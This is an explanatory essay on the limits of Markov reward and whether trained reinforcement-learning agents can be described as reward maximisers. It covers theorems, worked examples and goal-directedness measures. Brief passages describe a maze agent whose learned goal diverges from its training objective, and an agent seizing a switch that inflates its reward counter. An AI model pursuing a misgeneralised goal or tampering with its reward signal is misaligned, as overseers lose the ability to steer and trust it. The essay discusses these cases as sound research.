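# Do the limits of Markov reward undermine describing trained agents as reward maximisers?

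## Markov reward, and four things "reward maximiser" can mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. People often describe the trained agent as a "reward maximiser". This helps them predict what it will do in a new situation, because they can ask what it maximises and work out which actions would achieve that. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) defend this practice in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, arguing that if an agent behaves as if it had a certain goal, observers can make reasonable predictions about it, even in situations that nobody can test thoroughly beforehand.

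Markov reward, the standard form of reward, depends only on the agent's present situation and action. Since 2021 several theorems have established limits on it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are some tasks no Markov reward can capture. Whether such limits undermine describing trained agents as reward maximisers depends on what "reward maximiser" means, and it can mean at least four things.

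### States, policies and returns

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their RL textbook. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains a toy example that illustrates the parts of such a process. An agent learns to navigate mazes, earning a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red.

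A *state* describes the situation at one time step, here the layout of the maze and the agent's square. An *action* is a choice the agent can make, such as a step to the left. The *transition function*, written p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In a simple maze, a step into an open square always succeeds, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions, and it is stationary if it depends only on the current state.

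Rewards arrive one step at a time, so the theory needs a way to add them up. The *discounted return* is the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, in which the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, two routes through a maze compare as follows:

- Door on the third step (rewards 0, 0, 1): return = 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.
- Door on the fifth step (rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1): return = 0.9⁴ × 1 ≈ 0.66.

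With γ = 1, the routes would have the same return. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot earns a reward of 1 for escaping a maze, with no discounting. It shows no improvement because taking longer doesn't reduce its return.

The *value* of a policy in a given state is the expected return from following it from that state onwards. A policy of taking the short route half the time and the long one otherwise has a value of about 0.73 at the start. An agent maximises reward, in the technical sense, if it follows a policy with the highest attainable value. It may pass up a reward now for a larger one later.

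### Markov and history-based reward

A *Markov reward* is a number that depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. A reward for reaching a door is Markov if it is the same however the agent got there. A *history-based reward* can depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, if the designers give a reward of 1 for going through the door only when the agent has already visited a side room, two agents could take the same step through the same door and receive different rewards.

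Whether a reward is Markov depends on how the state is defined. Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must include every aspect of the past that matters for the future. If the designers add to the state a record of whether the agent has visited the side room, the side-room reward becomes a Markov reward. A maze of 20 squares then has 40 states instead of 20. So any claim that no Markov reward is adequate is about a particular environment and set of states.

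Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a general recipe for history-based reward. Take a utility function u that scores whole histories, with the empty history at zero, and pay the agent at each step the change in utility which that step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h is the history so far and t the newest step. The undiscounted payments add up to the utility of the whole history. The difficulty is memory, since computing such a reward can require a complete record of the past, and a bounded agent or observer may not have one.

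Abel and Dabney's group concentrated on Markov reward for a related reason. The number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that history-based rewards may be an unreasonable target for learning. The group also observes that Markov reward fits the ordinary notion of immediate worth, such as the cost of a solar panel. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) add that Markov rewards have a computational advantage because they suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that calculate the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it.

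### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the best-known statement of how much reward can express. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be understood as an attempt to maximise the expected sum, over time, of a single number that the agent receives. Sutton and Barto support it with examples. A robot learning to walk can earn reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a chess program can earn 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

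The reward hypothesis is a claim about goals in general. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes it to cover any goal a designer might conceive of, and *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (Skalse and Abate) rejects it outright. The hypothesis is not about the agents that training produces. Training could yield an agent with no goal even if the hypothesis is true, and the maze agent could be maximising a simple Markov reward even if the hypothesis is false because some other goal cannot be expressed as a reward.

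The 2021 theorems have the same scope. Abel and Dabney's group frame them with a thought experiment in which a designer, Alice, writes a reward function to convey a task to a learner, Bob. The theorems concern Alice's translation of her task into a reward. The set-up assumes that Bob is the standard reward-maximising agent, and the paper leaves the dynamics of learning for later work. Bowling and colleagues do consider goals that belong to the agent itself, but even there they start from an agent with preferences and ask which rewards could express them. Drawing conclusions from these results about what Bob is like after actual training requires a further inference.

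### Training reward, fitted reward and the agent's own goal

Some of the confusion arises because people use the word "reward" for different things. The *training reward* is the signal that the training algorithm uses to update the agent's parameters. A *fitted reward* is a function that an observer infers from the agent's behaviour to explain it, for instance by *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). An agent may also have its own goal, an internal criterion by which it selects actions. Hubinger and colleagues call these the base objective, the behavioural objective and the mesa-objective, respectively.

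In the maze agent, these can all differ. The training reward is given for reaching a door. An observer who watches only the training mazes can fit either "1 for reaching a door" or "1 for reaching something red", since the two functions give identical numbers in those mazes. The agent's own goal might be to reach doors or to reach red things, or it might have no goal. Training could have produced only a routine, such as "follow the left-hand wall and step into anything red", with nothing inside the agent that represents a destination.

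Hubinger and colleagues propose a new maze in which the doors are blue and some other objects are red. An agent that goes to the blue door has carried over its training objective, while one that goes to the red objects has not, even though it scored just as well in training. They point out that after training, the agent's actions depend only on its internal workings and no longer on the training reward. The maze shows whether an agent goes to doors or to red things, but an observer needs other tests to tell an agent that seeks red things from a wall-follower that steps into them.

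### Four readings of "reward maximiser"

The weakest claim is the *as-if reading*, that the agent's behaviour is optimal for some reward function. If any function will do, no observation counts against it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap, which is optimal for the objective that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to everything else. The claim can be false if we restrict the rewards. For example, we could require a Markov reward over the squares of the maze that makes the agent's behaviour strictly better than any alternative. An agent that turns left at a junction on its first visit, to look into the side room, and right on its second, to reach the door, is then a counterexample. A Markov reward ranks the two turns the same way on both visits, so they could both be optimal only if they tied.

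The *predictive reading* asks for more: one compact reward function predicts what the agent will do in situations that played no part in the fitting. Its ancestor is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. They imagine a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The hypothesis is that the mouse gets +1 for cheese and −1 for none. They model a mouse that pursues this utility with some degree of competence, choose the degree that fits best, and measure how well the model predicts the mouse's moves. The average log-probability of its predictions is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores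 0.69 and one that moves at random scores 0. (So does a mouse that always flees the cheese score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility.)

A score of this kind measures how well a reward function fits the behaviour already observed. The predictive reading also requires the function to succeed in new settings. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) connects this condition with goal-directedness too. For the maze agent, we can test this by making the doors blue. If the agent goes to red objects instead, a reward for reaching doors has failed, but a reward for reaching red objects still fits, so the predictive reading holds with that reward. The reading is in doubt if the agent goes to doors in some mazes, red objects in others and empty corners in the rest, and no short function covers all these cases. A function with a separate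 clause for every maze would fit the observed behaviour but would not help predict what the agent does in the next maze.

Even then, the reward may not be at fault, because an agent's behaviour in a new setting also depends on its beliefs about the world. Bellot and colleagues construct a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Two different world models agree on every probability in the data that its behaviour generates. Suppose a second drug then holds the patient's blood pressure at a fixed level. The treatments score 0.2 and 0.8 under one model and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so the best choice changes even though the utility function stays the same. A wrong prediction is therefore evidence against the combination of a reward and a set of assumed beliefs.

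On the *internal-goal reading*, the agent represents a goal that a reward function could express, and uses that goal to select its actions. The main rival explanation is habit. Abel and Ho describe how psychologists distinguish the two in rats by moving the water in a maze to a new location. If a rat stops going to the old spot after minimal training, that is evidence that it represents a goal. For the maze agent, experimenters could open a shortcut to the door in plain view on the agent's right. If the agent could perceive and use the shortcut but kept to the left-hand wall and walked past, that would be evidence against an internal goal.

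Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, think behaviour is insufficient partly because of that proviso, since failure may reflect a lack of ability. They also note that an agent with a different goal may behave well when doing so serves that goal. They therefore looked inside a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigated grid mazes on instruction. Probes, small models that read information out of a network's activations, recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with the map. But the stated goal did not fully explain the agent's moves. In mazes with a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it.

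A readable map shows that the information is present, but not that the agent steers by it. If researchers altered the encoded goal location and the agent walked on as before, that would be stronger evidence against the reading. It is also hard to decide what counts as a goal inside a network, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) warns that mechanistic accounts have trouble with this too.

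The most specific claim is the *reward-signal reading*: the agent pursues its training reward itself. Textbook language encourages it. Sutton and Barto write, in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote in *Three Dogmas*, that an RL agent is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, by contrast, holds that reward typically shapes an agent without becoming its goal. Imagine a switch in the maze that raises the reward counter with no door involved. If the agent pursues reward and understands the switch, it should go there. An agent that knows what the switch does, can reach it, and still goes to the door counts against the reading. One that has never learned of the switch is no evidence either way. (In Sutton and Barto's framework the case cannot arise, because they place the computation of reward beyond the agent's power to change at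 will. A real computer may offer no such guarantee.)

An argument against one of these readings need not count against the others. An agent that ignores the switch and heads reliably for red objects does not pursue reward, but a compact fitted reward predicts its behaviour well. The wall-follower may be just as predictable without having any internal goal, and a clumsy agent may have a goal but make so many mistakes that the goal predicts little of what it does. The agent that visits the side room before the door may represent exactly that aim and act on it. If the states are only squares, no Markov reward makes its behaviour strictly best, so the restricted as-if reading fails for it. The internal-goal reading can still hold, with the goal expressed as a history-based reward.

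## What the theorems prove about Markov reward

If a designer wants an agent to follow one stationary policy that never randomises, there is always a Markov reward that makes that policy best. But there may be no Markov reward that captures what the designer wants if they accept several policies, or care how the poorer policies compare with one another.

### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues use a grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook to explain why the poorer policies can matter. The grid measures four squares by three and contains a wall, a goal and a fire. People would normally describe the task as reaching the goal as quickly as possible. This doesn't settle whether walking into the fire is worse than staying at the start forever, which a designer would probably want to specify. The group therefore considers three kinds of task:

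- A *set of acceptable policies* is a list of the policies that count as good, with all others counting as bad.
- A *policy ordering* ranks policies from worse to better, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- A *trajectory ordering* ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, it could place every sequence that reaches the goal safely in under thirty steps above every sequence that does not.

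A reward *realises* a task if the values it produces match the task. In a policy ordering, a better policy must have a higher value from the start state. In a trajectory ordering, a better sequence must have a higher discounted return. For a set of acceptable policies, every acceptable policy must have the highest value, and every unacceptable one must have a lower value. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser condition, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

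The main theorem of "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" is that, for each of three kinds of task, "there exist (E, T) pairs for which no Markov reward function realizes T" in E, where E is an environment and T is a task. A single environment with two states is enough to prove this for all three kinds. The theorem doesn't show that every environment contains such tasks, or that designers often want them.

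### Choosing each action exactly once

An example environment has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent starts in s₀ and alternates between the states whichever action it takes. Its task is to choose a₁ in one state and a₂ in the other, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state.

There are four deterministic policies (policies that always choose the same action in the same state). The policy π₁₂ takes a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁, and the others are named in the same way. π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, while π₁₁ and π₂₂ are unacceptable.

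Under every policy, the agent is in s₀ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in s₁ at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The rewards it collects in s₀ therefore have a total discounted weight of w₀ = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and those in s₁ have a weight of w₁ = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …. The values of the four policies are:

- V₁₂ = w₀R(s₀, a₁) + w₁R(s₁, a₂)
- V₂₁ = w₀R(s₀, a₂) + w₁R(s₁, a₁)
- V₁₁ = w₀R(s₀, a₁) + w₁R(s₁, a₁)
- V₂₂ = w₀R(s₀, a₂) + w₁R(s₁, a₂)

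The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward realises the task, even under the looser condition.

With γ = 0.9, w₀ is about 5.26 and w₁ about 4.74. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for a₁ in s₀, 1 for a₂ in s₁, and 0 otherwise. Then π₁₂ has a value of 10, the highest possible, but π₂₁ has a value of 0. The unacceptable policies π₁₁ and π₂₂ lie in between, at 5.26 and 4.74. Making the reward depend on the next state as well wouldn't help, because the next state is the same whichever action the agent takes.

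The same equation rules out a policy ordering that ranks the two mixed policies above the two uniform ones. It also rules out the corresponding ordering of two-step trajectories, where the weights are 1 and γ.

Abel and colleagues add that no other discount factor or transition function would let a Markov reward express this task. This follows from a standard result about policy improvement: we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. If a reward ranks every acceptable policy above the rest, such a path from an acceptable policy never leaves the acceptable set. But π₁₂ and π₂₁ differ in both states, so every path between them passes through π₁₁ or π₂₂, which are unacceptable.

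The paper also gives a simpler counterexample, where two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The designer accepts one and rejects the other, but no reward can rank one above the other. This seems a weaker objection to Markov reward, because the agent behaves the same under both policies.

### Always moving in the same direction

A more natural task has the same structure as the two-state example. In a grid where the state is just the agent's square, a designer might accept four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes these four better than all others.

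Abel and colleagues give a similar example in a plain-language summary. A corridor runs around a central block, and the agent should go all the way around, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If both policies are optimal, both directions are optimal moves in every square. An agent that steps back and forth between two squares forever would therefore do just as well as one that completes the circuit. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the agent was already moving, and the state doesn't record this.

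Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, turn this observation into a general condition. Suppose we list the permitted actions for each state. The policies that take only permitted actions are exactly the optimal policies for some Markov reward, such as one that gives 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. Conversely, the optimal policies for any Markov reward can be described by such lists. So a Markov reward can permit several actions in each state, but it can't make the permitted action in one state depend on the agent's choice in another. It also can't make randomising the only optimal choice. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too.

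### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a Markov reward can express a given task. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

V^π = Σ ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a),

where ρ_π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy π takes action a in state s. Once the environment is fixed, we can calculate these weights, and the only unknowns are the rewards. Each requirement of the task then becomes a linear equation or inequality, and a linear programme, a standard method for solving systems of this kind, can find suitable rewards if there are any.

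For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure is:

1. List the "fringe", meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Calculate the weights for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to have a value at least ε lower.
4. Look for the rewards, within some fixed range, that make ε as large as possible.

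If the largest ε is positive, the rewards realise the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does. The programme can omit unacceptable policies outside the fringe. Any path of improvements from them to the best policy has to cross the fringe, so they can't be better than the fringe policies.

In the two-state example, the fringe consists of π₁₁ and π₂₂. The programme requires V₁₂ = V₂₁, V₁₁ + ε ≤ V₁₂ and V₂₂ + ε ≤ V₁₂. Adding the two inequalities and using the equality gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ V₁₂ + V₂₁. But V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁, so ε cannot be positive.

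The method's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but that size includes the description of the task. A full policy ordering for a grid with 20 squares and three actions would rank 3²⁰ policies, or about 3.5 billion. The method also works only if any number is allowed as a reward. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a policy ordering is expressible is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

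When a reward does exist, an agent may be able to learn from it. Abel and colleagues tested this in the grid with the fire, where 35% of the agent's moves slipped sideways. They counted two very cautious policies as acceptable, both of which never step towards the fire and rely on slips to get past it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, quickly found an acceptable policy using the rewards from the linear programme. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up matching the acceptable policies slightly less closely on average, because that reward makes somewhat different policies optimal.

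### How common are inexpressible tasks?

To test whether the two-state task is a rare case, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies and used the linear programme to check how many were expressible, with 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a randomly chosen transition function, and each set contained two policies. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed.

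In nearly every setting, some sets of policies could not be expressed with a Markov reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the sets grew larger and their policies less alike, and it was higher under the looser condition. According to the paper, these trends may be specific to the environments tested.

Skalse and Abate's condition helps explain why random sets of policies are often inexpressible. If two optimal policies differ in two states that the agent visits, then the policies that combine their choices are also optimal, so a set with only the original two is inexpressible. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies, and 72 of the other 80 differ from a given policy in at least two states.

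The experiment is good evidence that inexpressible sets are common among all possible sets of policies, but weak evidence about how often designers will encounter them. Two policies drawn at random usually have little in common, and no designer would choose a task that way. Many ordinary tasks, such as reaching a door by any shortest route, let the agent choose freely among the good actions in each state, and a Markov reward can express such tasks.

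### One reward for several environments

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who may not know which environment her learner, Bob, will face. They prove that some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, but not by any single reward in all of them.

Their example uses two environments with the same three states and two actions. From the start, the agent moves to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. The task is to take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. In one environment, a₁ keeps the agent in place and a₂ moves it to the other state, so an agent that does the task ends up staying in s₁. A reward of 1 for s₁ and −1 for s₂ realises the task. In the other environment, the effects of the actions are swapped, so an agent that does the task ends up staying in s₂, and the rewards must be swapped too.

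The proof only considers rewards that depend on the state alone. A reward that also depends on the action, giving 1 for taking a₁ in s₁ or a₂ in s₂ and 0 otherwise, would realise the task in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that other tasks have no common reward even when rewards can depend on the action, but they don't prove it. If Alice has a finite list of possible environments, she can put the requirements for all of them into one linear programme, which will find a common reward if there is one.

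Abel and colleagues list six assumptions behind their analysis:

- The reward is Markov and deterministic.
- The policies of interest are deterministic.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and its next state depends only on the current state and action.
- The discount factor is part of the environment, so Alice doesn't choose it.
- The analysis ignores the effect of reward on the learning process.
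- The value from the start state, or the return in the case of trajectories, determines whether a reward realises a task.

The two-state example doesn't depend on all of these. It still holds if the discount factor can be chosen freely and, according to the paper, if the acceptable policies have to be better from every state instead of only from the start.

### Which preferences a Markov reward can express

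Counterexamples show that some tasks are inexpressible, but they don't tell us which. Bowling and colleagues answered this question for goals that take the form of preferences. They consider preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives various possible histories with certain probabilities. Their starting point is four axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s. In terms of fruit and chocolate, which Bowling and colleagues use to explain some of them, the axioms are:

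- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, then some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

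Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the preferences do. Bowling and colleagues point out that this is enough for a history-based reward. A Markov reward also requires that the utility of a whole history break down into separate rewards for each step.

Silviu Pitis took an early step towards such a condition in 2019. He added axioms to the original four and derived a reward with a discount factor that can vary with the state and action. He also argued that a single fixed discount factor can't capture all the preferences we might consider rational.

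Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, simplified this to one extra axiom, which they call memorylessness: the agent's ranking of possible futures from a given state doesn't depend on how it got there. The utility of a step t followed by a trajectory τ is then

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The multiplier can be greater than 1, so memorylessness alone doesn't guarantee the usual sum of rewards. To get a plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom called additivity. It implies that an agent can optimise separate parts of a trajectory independently.

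Bowling and colleagues generalise both of these axioms with one that they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Let A and B be two lotteries, t a single step, and t·A the lottery in which the agent goes through t and then faces A. The axiom says that the agent is indifferent between these two mixtures:

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. Going through t first multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between A and B by γ(t).

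Suppose that A is an apple, B is a banana and t is a day's wait. With γ(t) = 1, both mixtures are coin tosses. One gives the agent either an apple after a day or a banana now, and the other gives it either a banana after a day or an apple now. The chances of waiting and of getting an apple are the same in both, and the agent has to be indifferent about which fruit comes late. With γ(t) = 0.5, a day's wait halves the apple's advantage over the banana. A two-thirds chance of an apple after a day (and otherwise a banana now) is then as good as a one-third chance of an apple now (and otherwise a banana after a day).

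Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and every history h that follows it. The proof is short. The first four axioms provide a utility function, which we can set to zero for the empty history. Let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. If we take A to be the history h and B to be the empty history, and multiply through by 1 + γ(t), the fifth axiom becomes the equation above. Applying it repeatedly gives a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The other direction follows by rearranging the same equation.

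The theorem gives a clear diagnosis of the two-state example. It implies that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

so an earlier step can weaken a preference between two futures or erase it, but can never reverse it. The designer in the two-state example needs a reversal: after a₁ in the first state, a₂ is better in the second, but after a₂ in the first state, a₁ is better. The counterexample with the unreachable state fails for another reason. Bowling and colleagues assume that preferences between policies come from the histories those policies produce, so two policies that always produce the same histories have to tie.

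Some familiar goals violate the axioms, such as maximising one quantity while keeping the expected value of another within a limit. For example, a delivery robot might have to be as fast as possible while causing expected damage of at most 1. A slow plan has a speed score of 5 and causes no damage, while a fast plan scores 10 and causes damage of 2. The robot should choose the slow plan, because the fast one breaks the limit. Mixing each plan equally with a third plan that scores 0 and causes no damage reverses this preference, which violates independence. The mixture with the fast plan scores 5 with expected damage of 1, which is within the limit, while the mixture with the slow plan scores only 2.5. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal of this kind can also violate continuity.

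Goals that penalise risk can violate the fifth axiom instead. In an example from the same paper, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action that gives 0 and one that gives 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember the first reward to follow it. Adding that reward to the state would solve the problem.

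### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Bowling and colleagues' axioms are precise but hard to apply to a particular task. Skalse and Abate therefore directly study three classes of task that people might want to give an agent. They focus on policy orderings rather than optimal policies because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward needs to rank the imperfect policies that training might find.

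The first class involves several objectives. Let J₁, …, J_k be the expected returns of a policy under k different rewards. A designer might rank policies by their worst score, by how many scores pass a threshold, or lexicographically, so that the second score only matters if two policies tie on the first. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward expresses such a ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does so too:

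R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a).

The proof uses the same weighted visits as the linear programme. Each return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If one reward captures the ranking, policies that tie on all k objectives also have to tie under that reward. A linear function that can't change unless one of k other linear functions changes must be a weighted sum of them. (Skalse and Abate also have to show that actual policies cover enough combinations of visits for this argument to work.)

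This rules out some rankings of policies by their worst score. Suppose one policy scores 1 and 0 on two objectives, another scores 0 and 1, and a third picks between them by coin toss and scores 0.5 on each. Ranked by worst score, the third policy comes first with 0.5, and the others get 0. But under any weighted sum, the third policy's score is the average of the other two, and an average can't exceed both, so no Markov reward produces this ranking.

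The result for lexicographic rankings depends more on including policies that randomise. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero gap between their scores on the first objective. A large enough weight on that objective then reproduces their lexicographic ranking. The gaps between randomised policies can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight works for every pair. A designer who only needs to compare deterministic policies can express the ranking with a Markov reward, although finding the right weight requires some knowledge of the environment.

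The next class is risk-sensitive tasks. Skalse and Abate describe a choice between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble's expected return is higher, at 5.5, so an ordinary reward-maximising agent takes it. Economists usually model a more cautious agent with a utility function that flattens out as the amount grows, such as the square root. The certain option then has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble an expected utility of about 1.66, so the cautious agent takes the certain option. Can we write a new Markov reward whose return is always the square root of the old one?

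Skalse and Abate prove that we can't. If two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their returns G₁ and G₂ satisfy

G₁ = bG₂ + a,

with b greater than 0. Changes of this kind, called affine transformations, only rescale the returns and shift them by a constant. The gamble's expected return stays higher than the certain return, so the agent still takes the gamble. The same theorem rules out the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic functions that economists often use for risk aversion.

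The condition on the discount factor comes from the proof, which builds sequences from two alternating elements, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor below 0.5, this method could not produce some numbers. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem still holds for these lower values, but they note that people almost always use higher ones in practice.

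More importantly, the theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. If each state in the environment has only one possible past, the designer can transform the returns however she likes. For the single choice above, she could assign a reward of 2.24 to the certain option and 3.32 to winning the gamble, and the agent would choose the certain option. Skalse and Abate reply that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the new reward would not have the same effect in a different one.

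Their last class, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent never has to return, but it must always be able to. Skalse and Abate represent such a task with a reward that depends on the transition function as well as on the state and action. The reward might be −1 for entering any state from which the agent can't get back to the start.

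The transition function is fixed in any one environment, so we can compute this reward for every state and action to get an ordinary Markov reward. But no single Markov reward produces the right policy ordering in all environments, except in trivial cases where the transition function makes no real difference to the task. For example, two mazes might have the same squares and moves, but a certain door locks behind the agent in the first and opens from both sides in the second. Stepping through the door deserves a penalty only in the first maze.

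Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. Their practical claim is more open to dispute. They argue that a separate reward for each environment isn't good enough, because the designer would have to list by hand every state from which the agent can return. That defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue tasks in environments the designer doesn't fully understand. This objection is strong for a robot in an unfamiliar building but weak for a small maze with a known map.

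Designers can still train agents on many of these tasks by other means. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for lexicographic and constrained objectives and for risk-sensitive learning. They also sketch a method for modal tasks. The agent separately learns how well it could achieve certain side goals, such as returning to the start, and uses these estimates to calculate its main reward. They have not implemented the method, but they expect it to converge to an optimal policy in small environments.

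## The case that the limits undermine the description

An observer who calls a trained agent a reward maximiser usually has in mind a simple reward that gives each action or outcome a fixed worth. This description fails if the agent has dispositions that no Markov reward can express. For example, the agent might refuse to give up any safety for any gain in speed, share its effort between several needs, avoid gambles or keep its options open. If the observer fitted a Markov reward to such an agent, they would get some of its behaviour wrong, however much data they collected.

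### An agent that balances two needs

An agent in an environment with a single state might have two actions, eat and drink. It always takes whichever action it has taken less often, and eats when the two are level. Left alone, it alternates. If someone makes it eat three times at the start, it drinks three times before it begins to alternate.

With only one state, a Markov reward consists of two numbers, R(eat) and R(drink). If R(eat) is larger, replacing any drink with a meal raises the discounted return, so only constant eating is optimal. Likewise, only constant drinking is optimal if R(drink) is larger. The agent's behaviour is therefore optimal only if both rewards equal the same number c. But then every sequence of actions has the same return, c/(1 − γ), so every behaviour is optimal, including constant eating and choosing by coin toss. Such a reward cannot be used to predict what the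 agent will do.

Assuming that the agent makes mistakes doesn't help. The usual models of an imperfect maximiser make better actions more likely, so in a single state the agent eats with the same probability at every step. This agent eats half the time, so the best fit is a probability of 0.5. It scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, the same as an agent that acts at random, even though anyone who knows its rule can predict every action.

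Skalse and Abate use a similar case to explain why Markov rewards struggle with several objectives. One action earns one kind of reward, a second action earns another kind, and the agent should make the smaller total as large as possible. Its best choice can then depend on what it has already collected. (If the observer adds a running tally to the state, a Markov reward can describe the agent after all. This is the main reply to the example.)

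The example counts against the predictive reading, and against the as-if reading if the reward has to make the agent's behaviour strictly best. It leaves the internal-goal reading open. The agent may well represent its two needs and act to balance them, but a Markov reward over a single state can't express that goal.

Differences in patience can make behaviour depend on the past too. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines an agent that chooses each day between work and play, again with a single state. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the agent discounts later play by a factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives these values:

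- Always play: 1.00
- Always work: 3.00
- Play once, then always work: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20
- Play twice, then always work: 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 ≈ 3.18

The best plan is to play exactly once, which requires the agent to remember whether it has already played. If it instead makes a fresh plan every morning, it plays every day and gets the worst result on the list. An observer might then fit a reward of 1 for play and 0 for work, which matches everything the agent has done. But if someone offered the agent a binding schedule, it would choose one day of play followed by work forever, not the constant play that the fitted reward predicts.

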